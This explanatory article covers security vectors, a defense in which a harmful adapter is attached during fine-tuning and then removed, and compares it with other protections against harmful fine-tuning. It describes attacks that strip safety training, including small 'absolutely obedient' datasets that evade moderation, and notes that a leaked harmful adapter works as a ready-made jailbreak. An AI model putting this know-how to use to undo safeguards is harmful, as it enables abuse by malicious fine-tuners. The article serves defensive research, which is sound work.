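# Security vectors: a defense that keeps language models from learning harmful behavior during fine-tuning

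## Why can fine-tuning undo a model's safety training?

Security vectors are small sets of extra parameters meant to keep a language model from learning harmful behavior from its training data. A developer trains them on harmful examples, attaches them to the model during further training, and then removes them. Xin Zhou and five colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai proposed them in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, a November 2023 preprint marked "work in progress".

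A revised paper with the same title, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. It has a seventh author, Yujian Wei of Nihon Fukushi University, and extends the experiments from harmful answers to deliberately false ones. It also adds a term to the training objective that protects unrelated behavior from the method's side effects.

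### Fine-tuning, loss and gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine the probability of each possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular use, such as answering a company's customers or filling in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a common form, in which the developer supplies prompts with correct responses. Training then nudges the parameters to make those responses more probable.

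The loss measures how far the model still is from the target responses. For a prompt $X$ and a target response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, X; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before the $j$-th. A target token that already has probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a step the other way:

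$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \nabla_\theta L.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Security vectors depend entirely on the fact that when the model's predictions already match the target, the gradient is close to zero and the step barely changes the model.

Developers train a safety-aligned model to refuse harmful requests, using example refusals or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the same parameters that produce these refusals. Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety-aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability, so a harmful training example can produce a high loss and change the parameters substantially, especially when the model refuses reliably.

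### Adapters that come off again

Fine-tuning need not touch the model's own parameters, its backbone. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, the backbone stays fixed and training adjusts a small add-on. Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, which turns an input $x$ into an output $h$. LoRA adds a second path beside it:

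$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

$B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. In practice, a constant, $\alpha / r$, scales the added term. If $W_0$ is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million parameters. An adapter of rank 64, which the Fudan group used, adds 64 × (4096 + 4096) = 524,288 parameters, or about 3 percent of the number in $W_0$.

$B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes $B$. Even after the adapter is merged into the backbone, subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$. This makes adapters convenient for behavior that a developer wants to switch on and off. A security vector is one of these adapters, so despite its name, it is a set of matrices.

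### Three routes to lost safety

Harmful fine-tuning makes a safety-aligned model comply with harmful requests, whether or not that was the intent. Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of data, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The Fudan preprint was published in response within weeks.

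The most obvious kind of data consists of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A hundred such pairs removed most of the refusals in both models, and ten were nearly enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another dataset held only ten conversations, which contained no toxic content but trained the model to obey the user completely. It worked almost as well, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged it. The last kind consisted of popular public collections of harmless, everyday instructions and answers that an honest customer might use. The table gives the share of the 330 instructions whose answers received the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning.

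| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes for the damage from harmless data and do not decide between them. The model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Either way, screening the data for harmful examples cannot fully prevent the damage, because harmless datasets contain none. Mixing refusals into harmful data helped only partly. With 100 safe examples added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0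 percent, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defenses, against nine kinds of attack. They searched over training settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only results where the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model's worst result exceeded 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmless fine-tuning still raised harmfulness, though by much less. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but shorter trials found models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to corrupt.

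Something of the safety training does survive. In November 2026 Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which the models complied with 97 to 98 percent of a set of harmful coding requests. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell harmful requests from benign ones. In the later layers these classifiers scored above 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, about as well as before the fine-tuning. So the information that a request was harmful was still there, and the model no longer acted on it. (The classifiers were new for each model, so the result does not prove that the original refusal machinery remained intact.)

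*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that safety training pushes harmful abilities aside rather than replacing them, and that it resides in a small proportion of the model's weights. If so, a few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to undo it, because the model already has most of the harmful abilities and few weights need to change.

### Who runs the training

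A defender's options depend on who runs the fine-tuning. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads data, the model's provider trains on it, and the customer can use the resulting model but doesn't hold its weights. A malicious customer therefore controls little besides the data. The provider chooses the training procedure and can add, freeze or remove parameters.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and retrain them, so the developer's last chance to intervene is before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity.

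Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by whether the defender must control fine-tuning. Defenses that act during or after fine-tuning require that control, and only those built into the model beforehand go with it when someone downloads it. Security vectors act during fine-tuning, so an attacker who holds the weights can leave them off, however well they are designed. But a cooperative user of an open-weight model, such as a firm that trains a downloaded model on data it has not fully checked, has good reason to attach them. Zhou and colleagues had individual users in mind as well as companies that sell fine-tuning.

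OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and lists January 6, 2027 as the date from which it will restrict customers' ability to create new training jobs. As a result, one of the best-known services where a provider could have applied a defense like security vectors is shrinking.

### Four conditions for a defense

A defense that stops harmful fine-tuning by ruining the model is easy to build but useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, draws partly on the Fudan preprint and proposes four conditions to rule out such defenses.

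Resistance comes first. Let $f$ be some measure of harmfulness, $\phi$ the highest value that the defender will accept, and $M^*_t$ the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Resistance is strong if

$$f(M^*_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so that no amount of training makes the model unacceptably harmful. It is weak if training does eventually push the model over the threshold, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford. Stability requires the defended model to do about as well on harmless tasks as the original.

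Generalization means that the defense works against harmful data the defender has never seen, which matters because attackers do not share their datasets in advance. A defense built from some examples of toxic text should hold against other toxic text and, more ambitiously, against a different kind of harm, such as answers to dangerous questions. Trainability means that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still recommend it, because people with harmless projects would otherwise have a reason to remove the defense.

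These conditions are meant mainly for defenders who do not control the fine-tuning, and their relative importance changes when the provider runs it. Trainability becomes essential, because customers are paying for a model that can learn new tasks. A removable adapter meets the strict stability condition almost automatically, since it leaves the original model unchanged until training starts, so the provider needs to check the fine-tuned model instead. Generalization remains just as important, because the provider must prepare its defense before it sees what customers upload.

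*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), a paper on hardening open-weight models, still uses the scheme, grading its method by resistance, preserved usefulness and trainability. It reports that the method slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, which is weak resistance in Rosati's terms.

### Training on harm without learning it

Most remedies so far try to keep harmful examples out of the data or to outweigh them with good ones. The Fudan group asked whether a model could train on an unfiltered dataset containing harmful examples and learn everything from it except the harmful behavior.

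Machine unlearning tries to make a model forget something it has already learned, typically from personal data that its owner wants withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues instead wanted to keep the model from learning harmful behavior during fine-tuning.

The idea behind security vectors came from image recognition. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs online without commercial models learning from them. They added noise to each image, invisible to the eye and chosen to make the model's loss on that image as small as possible. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the model learns almost nothing from the picture itself. To find the noise, they alternated between adjusting a model and adjusting the noise, each time to lower the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 94.8 percent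 accuracy after training on clean images but only 19.9 percent after training on the treated ones.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) showed that adversarial training, in which the trainer deliberately perturbs the inputs to raise the loss, could overcome this protection and let models learn from the data despite the noise. Applying the method to text posed a more basic problem, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and sentences vary in length while images in a dataset usually don't.

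Huang and colleagues altered the data because a person posting a photograph has no say in how others train on it. A company that hosts fine-tuning controls the training but has to work with whatever data users submit. The Fudan group therefore left the data alone and put the part that lowers the loss into the model, as an adapter that is present during training and removed afterwards. A security vector also has to be more selective than the earlier method, which made whole images useless for training. It has to block one kind of behavior while letting the model learn everything else in the data.

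## How do security vectors keep a model from learning harmful behavior?

Zhou and colleagues built their method on the fact that a model learns little from an example it already predicts well. During fine-tuning, they attach an adapter that makes the model give harmful answers. The model then already predicts harmful examples well, so the backbone learns little from them.

### Learning from errors

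Take a single token. The model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If the target is token $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and differentiating with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

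where $y_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. So the gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the target, which Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call the prediction error. The chain rule carries it back to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - y),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. When $p - y$ is close to zero, so is the gradient, unless $J$ happens to be very large.

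As a hypothetical example, suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with an answer that begins with "Sure". A safety-aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 and the first word of a refusal 0.90, so the loss is 3.91 and the error on "Sure" is 0.98. A training step raises the score of "Sure" in proportion to 0.98 and lowers the score of the refusal in proportion to 0.90, which both teaches compliance and weakens the refusal. If an attached adapter raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.95, the loss and the error both drop to 0.05, and the downward push on all the other tokens combined is also only 0.05. The example then pushes on the output scores about a twentieth as hard.

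A harmless example should keep its full effect on training. In the Fudan group's illustration, the user's data also contains a request to say who Sam is in a fixed format. An adapter trained on harmful answers does not help predict that format, so the error stays large and the backbone learns the format.

Zhou and colleagues argued for this mechanism but did not measure the gradients. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, did. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a copy that they had jailbroken using a harmful adapter. For both models they computed gradients $g_i$ on 1,000 harmful examples and 1,000 grade-school math problems. They then projected the gradients onto a direction $v$ in parameter space that stands for safety, taken from the weights of an adapter trained to make the model safer:

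$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A negative $S$ means training erodes safety. The ordinary model had negative scores on both kinds of data, which fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. The jailbroken copy scored near zero on both. Its gradients on the math problems were about as large as the ordinary model's and pointed in nearly the same direction, so it could still learn math.

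The small-error argument does not predict the near-zero score on math, since a harmful adapter does not make math answers easier to guess. Perhaps a model that has already stopped refusing has little refusal left for training to erode. The measurements are not enough to confirm this, because Ham and colleagues took the safety scores from the first half of the network, where the contrast was clearest, and the size of the math gradients from the second half. They also did this analysis on only one model.

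### Train, attach, remove

The first stage takes place before any user data arrives. The developer keeps the backbone $\theta$ fixed and trains only the adapter $\theta_s$, on a set of harmful requests and answers $D_{\text{harm}}$:

$$\theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D_{\text{harm}}} \, L\big(f(X; \theta, \theta_s), Y\big).$$

Here $f(X; \theta, \theta_s)$ is the model's prediction with the adapter attached. Zhou and colleagues chose 100 examples with high harmfulness ratings from Anthropic's published collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from language models. They trained the adapter for ten passes over these examples in the 2024 paper and for thirty in the preprint.

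The adapter has to make the model thoroughly harmful, or the errors stay large. When Ham and colleagues trained their version on only 100 examples, a classifier flagged 23.8 percent of the jailbroken model's answers as harmful, and 20.8 percent after the complete defense had run. With 500 examples, those figures were 84.1 and 11.0 percent. The Fudan group succeeded with 100 examples, but it made ten passes over the data. Ham and colleagues made three by default, so their 100-example adapter may have had too little training.

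In the second stage the developer attaches the finished adapter, freezes it, and trains the backbone on the user's dataset $D_{\text{sft}}$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D_{\text{sft}}} \, L\big(f(X; \theta, \theta_s^*), Y\big).$$

The adapter contributes to every prediction, and so affects every error, but fine-tuning updates only the backbone, whereas ordinary LoRA training updates the adapter and freezes the backbone. Nobody has to sort the user's examples into harmful and harmless, because harmful examples produce small errors while the adapter is active and so change the backbone little.

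Finally, the developer removes the adapter and uses the fine-tuned backbone alone, so the prediction is $f(X; \theta^*)$. The provider can keep the adapter for the next customer but must keep it secure, because anyone who obtains both the adapter and the backbone has a ready-made jailbreak. Ham and colleagues give this warning about their own version.

### Keeping up with a moving backbone

An adapter trained against a fixed backbone may fit badly once the backbone starts to move, and the backbone has to move if it is to learn the user's task. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second phase to the adapter's training, which simulates some of that movement:

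$$\arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D_{\text{harm}}} \Big[ \min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X; \theta, \theta_s), Y\big) \Big].$$

The inner minimization adjusts the adapter to lower the loss on harmful data. The outer minimization adjusts the backbone to lower the same loss, as fine-tuning on harmful data would. The two alternate, with three adapter steps for every backbone step, so the adapter trains against a series of slightly shifted backbones. The formula is a little misleading because its outer $\arg\min$ returns a backbone, while the developer wants the adapter. The user's fine-tuning then starts from the original, safe backbone.

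This min-min scheme comes from work on unlearnable images, in which Huang and colleagues warned against using too many of the steps to train the model, because the model and the noise minimize the same loss. If the simulated backbone learned the harmful answers, the loss would fall without the adapter contributing. The Fudan version starts the simulation only after 80 percent of the adapter's training steps. With 100 examples in batches of 32, ten passes take about 40 steps, so the simulation runs during roughly the last eight.

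This simulation is short compared with fine-tuning runs of up to 1,000 harmful examples, and it prepares the adapter only for changes about as large as those it simulates. In the preprint, protection weakened when the actual fine-tuning used a higher learning rate than the adapter's training did.

### Sparing unrelated behavior

An adapter trained only to give harmful answers may change other answers as well. If it does, the errors on harmless data are no longer the backbone's own. The backbone may skip something the adapter already supplies, or learn to correct an oddity that will disappear with the adapter. The extra term in the 2024 paper is meant to prevent this:

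$$\arg\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D} \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(X; \theta) \,\|\, f(X; \theta, \theta_s)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the model's predictions without and with the adapter on a dataset $D$ unrelated to the harmful behavior. Zhou and colleagues used 200 examples from LIMA, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, and gave the term a weight of 0.01 in most of their runs.

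They tested both additions by leaving out one at a time. The plain Llama-2-7B model they used has no safety training, so they first trained it on 100 harmless examples to give it a safe starting point. They then fine-tuned it on LIMA mixed with 100 harmful examples. The harmful score is the average rating, from 1 (harmless) to 5, that GPT-3.5 gave the model's answers to 100 harmful requests. MT-Bench grades conversations with several turns, and higher scores are better.

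| Method | Harmful score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Full security vector | 1.97 | 5.69 |
| Without min-min | 2.66 | 5.20 |
| Without the KL term | 1.04 | 4.20 |

Without min-min, the frozen adapter still produces about two thirds of the drop in the harmful score. Min-min produces the rest and also helps the model learn its task.

Leaving out the KL term lowers the harmful score from 1.97 to 1.04, but this is a doubtful improvement. Fine-tuning on LIMA alone, with no harmful examples and no defense, gave a score of 1.98, so the full method's 1.97 is about what one would expect if the harmful examples had not been there. The lower score without the KL term suggests that the unrestrained adapter also blocked some of what LIMA teaches. The fall in MT-Bench from 5.69 to 4.20 also suggests this, and a model that follows instructions badly is less useful for harmful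 requests too.

The two kinds of learning are hard to separate here, plausibly because the 100 harmful examples are also examples of answering what the user asks, the skill that the plain model was supposed to learn from LIMA. An adapter that has learned this skill along with the harmful behavior will reduce the errors on both the harmful examples and LIMA. The KL term limits this overlap but lets a little more harmful behavior through.

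Ham and colleagues dropped the term and saw no such damage. With their adapter alone, the model scored 75.4 percent on math problems, compared with 72.2 percent with their reproduction of security vectors and 68.4 percent with no defense. But they started from a chat model that already followed instructions and taught it math, which has little in common with answering harmful requests.

### A small gradient is not zero

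The worked example can be pushed further to see what happens over many steps. Suppose the model chooses only between "Sure" and a refusal. Let $b$ be the backbone's own preference for "Sure", measured as the difference between the two scores, and let the adapter add a fixed amount $s$ to it. Repeating the same harmful example in very small steps of size $\eta$ moves the backbone from $b_0$ to $b_1$ after $T$ steps, where

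$$\eta T = (b_1 - b_0) + e^{s}\,(e^{b_1} - e^{b_0}).$$

Without an adapter, raising the backbone's own probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.5 takes $\eta T \approx 4.9$. With an adapter that lifts the starting probability to 0.95, it takes $\eta T \approx 916$, or roughly 190 times as many steps. A real network is far more complicated, but even in this idealized version the adapter delays the harm without ruling it out, which is weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' terms.

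*Antibody* (2026), another defense that tries to keep harmful gradients small, describes them as negligible "at the beginning of the fine-tuning stage". During fine-tuning, it also uses a loss that weights each example separately to reduce the influence of harmful ones.

The choice of optimizer also complicates the argument. Zhou and colleagues explain their method with plain gradient descent, in which a gradient one twentieth the size produces a step one twentieth the size. But they trained the backbone with Adafactor, which divides gradients by a running estimate of their recent size. In a mixed dataset, the harmless examples keep that estimate high, so the harmful examples still have relatively little effect. If every example is harmful, all the gradients shrink together and the division largely undoes the shrinking, so most of the 190-fold delay in the idealized calculation would disappear.

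But security vectors also worked on purely harmful data in the Fudan tests, so small gradients are probably not the whole explanation. The remaining gradient may no longer push the model to stop refusing harmful requests. That would fit the measurements by Ham and colleagues, though nobody has tested it directly.

### What happens when the adapter comes off

During fine-tuning, the loss is always computed with the backbone and the adapter together. Users will use the backbone alone, and no term in the objective measures how it behaves without the adapter. If the backbone has hardly moved in harmful directions, removing the adapter in the worked example raises the loss on "Sure" from 0.05 to about 3.91, and the model refuses again. The method relies on this outcome, but nothing in the training enforces it.

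Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, make this their main objection. Their own defense also changes the model after fine-tuning, but it adds something where security vectors take something away. It looks for a perturbation $\varepsilon$ of the model's parameters $w$ that raises the loss on harmful data as much as possible:

$$\max_{w} \; \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} \; \lambda \big( h(w + \varepsilon) - h(w) \big) - g(w).$$

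Here $h$ is the loss on harmful examples that the provider holds, $g$ is the loss on the user's data, $\rho$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts against learning the task. At each step the algorithm points the perturbation along the gradient of the harmful loss,

$$\varepsilon^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert},$$

and then updates $w$ so that it fits the user's data while leaving the perturbation plenty of effect. When fine-tuning ends, the provider adds the last perturbation to the model.

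Wang and colleagues learned of security vectors only while preparing the final version of their paper. They saw a similarity to their own method, since both let the harmful loss fall during fine-tuning and raise it again afterwards. But a security vector is fixed before fine-tuning begins, and they argue that its formulation does not explicitly guarantee that removing it raises the harmful loss as much as possible.

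The objection is correct, although Panacea's own guarantee is limited. The formula for $\varepsilon^*$ gives the steepest increase in loss only while the loss is approximately linear near $w$, and only for the provider's harmful examples. A high loss on those answers means that the model is unlikely to produce those particular words, but it doesn't ensure that the model refuses.

Ham and colleagues compared security vectors with Panacea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When a tenth of the user's data was harmful, a classifier flagged 22.1 percent of answers as harmful with security vectors and 36.2 percent with Panacea. When all of it was harmful, the figures were 23.9 and 64.2 percent. Panacea did better only on entirely harmless data, with 19.9 percent against 24.3. It also took 18 minutes of computing per customer, compared with 4 for security vectors, although a security vector needs about 38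 minutes of preparation once. Ham and colleagues were promoting a rival to both methods, and Panacea's results varied widely between runs. Still, Panacea gave weaker protection whenever harmful data was present, despite having the more explicit objective.

Removing the harmful adapter can at best restore the original model's safety, which may itself be imperfect. The defense can therefore add safety back by training a second adapter to produce refusals while the harmful one is attached, then merging this refusal adapter into the model after fine-tuning. In the standard test, using the harmful adapter alone left 18.0 percent of answers flagged. Merging in the refusal adapter cut that to 4.7 percent, but math accuracy fell from 75.4 to 74.0 percent. The final version removes the parts of the refusal adapter that overlap with what the user's data taught. It reached 77.5 percent accuracy, with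 8.4 percent of answers flagged.

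## How well do security vectors work, and when do they fail?

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-aligned chat model from 2023. They fine-tuned it with and without a security vector, then gave each version 100 harmful instructions, a test set they call RedTeam. These instructions, the harmful fine-tuning examples and the 100 examples used to create the vector came from the same Anthropic collection, but the three sets didn't overlap.

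The Fudan group had GPT-3.5 rate the answers, giving it a company's usage policy and instructing it to give reasons before each rating. The group reports the mean rating as the harmful score and the share of answers rated 5, the worst rating, as the harmful rate.

### Results on a chat model

The harmful fine-tuning data consisted of 100 or 1,000 openly harmful examples, or the ten conversations about total obedience that Qi and colleagues had used. The Fudan group tested whether the model could still learn something new by having GPT-4 invent 100 people and training the model to describe each one in a fixed format, such as "(John Smith, 18 years old, Student, American, New York)". They counted only exact matches as correct.

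| Fine-tuning data | Harmful rate, no defense | Harmful rate, security vector | Profiles correct, no defense | Profiles correct, security vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 obedience examples | 84% | 0% | – | – |
| 100 harmful examples | 73% | 0% | – | – |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 72% | 0% | – | – |
| 100 profiles | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Profiles + 100 harmful | 62% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Profiles + 1,000 harmful | 72% | 0% | 97% | 100% |

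After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples with the vector attached, the model's harmful score was 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the original model. On two further test sets, covering hateful speech and controversial topics, the harmful rate was also 0 percent in every run with the vector. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues trained the defended model for more passes through the data than the undefended one, to give it a fair chance to learn the harmful behavior.

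The profile test is easier than it looks, because the model trained on the same 100 profiles it later had to recite. A perfect result shows that the backbone can still memorize facts and a format, which is less than most customers want from fine-tuning. The vector also unexpectedly limited the damage to the model's conversational ability. Fine-tuning on the profiles alone cut its MT-Bench conversation score from 6.94 to 3.80 without the vector, but only to 6.01 with it.

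The obedience examples are the most informative case. They contain no harmful answers, so an adapter trained on harmful answers has no obvious way to predict them, and the model did learn from them. When asked how to start shoplifting, it called itself "AOA", the Absolutely Obedient Agent from the training data, but refused to help. Small prediction errors alone can't explain why the refusal survived even though the backbone had changed. A better explanation may be that fine-tuning has little refusal left to remove from a model that is already jailbroken.

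### A weaker result on a plain model

Security vectors protected the plain Llama-2-7B less well. The Fudan group first had to make this model safe, then fine-tuned it on LIMA and harmful examples. With 1,000 harmful examples, the harmful rate on RedTeam was 78 percent without a defense and 24 percent with the vector.

Much of that 24 percent probably comes from LIMA. Fine-tuning on LIMA alone gave a rate of 20 percent without the vector and 17 percent with it, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vector makes the mixed data about as safe as LIMA. But averaged over all three test sets, the rate with the vector attached was 12 percent after LIMA alone and 25 percent after LIMA plus 1,000 harmful examples, so the model still learned some of the harmful behavior.

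The setup also favored the vector. The Fudan group took the examples for the KL term from LIMA, which later served as the user's harmless data, and halved the term's weight for the run with 1,000 harmful examples. A provider that builds one vector in advance for all its customers could not tailor it to each customer's data in these ways.

### False answers and other models

The same procedure also worked against wrong factual answers. GPT-4 wrote 100 deliberately wrong answers for building a vector and another 100 for fine-tuning. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, measured how often the model ranked the true answer above the false ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 29.1 percent before fine-tuning, 21.4 percent after fine-tuning on the wrong answers, and 29.4 percent after fine-tuning on them with the vector. When the data also contained the invented profiles, the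 model scored 20.1 percent without the vector and 27.2 percent with it, and it still learned every profile with the vector.

A security vector mostly blocks only the behavior it was built for. When the Fudan group attached the vector for false answers and fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, the harmful score was only slightly lower than with no vector. The vector for harmful answers likewise gave only slight protection against learning falsehoods. A provider worried about several kinds of bad behavior would therefore need several vectors, or one built from examples of all of them, and the group tested neither option.

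Two other chat models of the same size gave results close to Llama's. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a harmful rate of 82 percent without a defense and 5 percent with a vector, compared with 6 percent before fine-tuning. Qwen-7B-Chat's rate was 86 percent without a defense and 2 percent with a vector, compared with 1 percent before fine-tuning. Neither model was given the harder test of learning a new task at the same time.

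### Comparison with other defenses

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. Safe replay adds as many refusals to the fine-tuning data as there are harmful examples. Negated LoRA trains an adapter on harmful data and subtracts it from the model's weights. For the third, they adapted unlearnable images to text by adding noise to the numerical representation of each word. Since texts vary in length, they optimized the noise for each position and averaged it.

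| Method | Harmful score, 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench | Harmful score, LIMA + 100 harmful | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.28 | 6.38 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Safe replay | 2.41 | 6.61 | 3.74 | 5.31 |
| Negated LoRA, strength 0.3 | 1.23 | 6.02 | – | – |
| Unlearnable noise | 1.10 | 6.94 | 2.76 | 5.23 |
| Security vector | 1.01 | 6.67 | 1.97 | 5.69 |

The first two columns of figures are for the chat model, and the last two are for the plain model. On purely harmful data, noise did almost as well as a security vector and preserved slightly more conversational ability. The vector did better on mixed data, where the defense has to stop the model from learning from harmful examples while letting it learn from the rest. The harmful score was 1.97 with the vector and 2.76 with noise.

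How well negated LoRA works depends heavily on how much of the adapter is subtracted. At strength 0.5, the MT-Bench score collapsed to 1.17, and the harmful score rose to 2.46 even though only 2 percent of answers received the worst rating. Perhaps the judge gave middling ratings to answers that made little sense. The Fudan group did not test this method on the mixed data.

### Where the protection weakens

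A security vector can fail if its rank is too low, because the rank of the adapter limits how complicated a change it can make to the model. In the original paper's tests, even a rank-1 vector kept the harmful rate at 0 percent when the fine-tuning data contained 100 harmful examples. With 1,000 harmful examples, the rate rose to 25 percent at rank 1 and 10 percent at rank 8, but stayed at 0 at ranks 32 and 64. Adapters are small compared with the backbone, so a provider has little reason to choose a low rank.

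Training the vector on narrow data is a more serious problem, since no provider knows what its customers will upload. Zhou and colleagues built a vector from AdvBench, a collection of varied harmful instructions whose answers all open with much the same words, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial for". They then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 of the more varied Anthropic examples. The harmful rate on RedTeam was 29 percent, compared with 73 percent without a defense. In the reverse test, the usual vector, built from the varied examples, held the rate to 1 percent after fine-tuning on AdvBench, compared with 95 percent without a defense.

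The paper attributes the difference to diversity and suggests that the varied data may have included examples similar to AdvBench's. The form of the answers probably matters too. An adapter that has mainly learned a stock opening lowers the errors on the first few words of a harmful answer but may barely lower them on the rest. A provider would therefore do better to collect harmful examples in as many styles as possible. Even so, 100 varied examples from one source are weak evidence of how a vector would cope with harmful data in, say, another language or a specialized technical field.

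The learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues built the vector at a learning rate of 0.001, then fine-tuned on profiles and harmful examples at several different rates. The protection held at most of these rates, regardless of how many passes the model made through the data. At 0.005 the model became noticeably more harmful, though still much less so than without the vector. They guessed that the backbone was changing more than the vector had been built to handle. When they built a new vector at 0.005, it worked at that rate. These results come from only 20 test instructions.

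The fix suits a company that hosts fine-tuning, because the company can set or cap the learning rate and build the vector to match. Someone who downloads a vector for an open-weight model would have to know the learning rate it was built for.

### An outside test

Rosati and colleagues compared security vectors and several other defenses with their own, representation noising, which removes information about harmful text from a model before release. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, at three learning rates. A small classifier, trained on 330,000 human-labeled pairs from the same dataset, then gave each answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The original model scored 0.05.

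| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defense | Security vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The vector stopped almost all of the harmful learning at the lowest rate but little of it at the highest. It still did better than every other defense in this test except representation noising, whose score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 at all rates. In a second test, the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text, and the vector's protection again weakened at higher rates, though less severely. The toxicity score with the vector was 0.16 at the lowest rate and 0.35 at the highest, compared with 0.40 and 0.71 without a defense.

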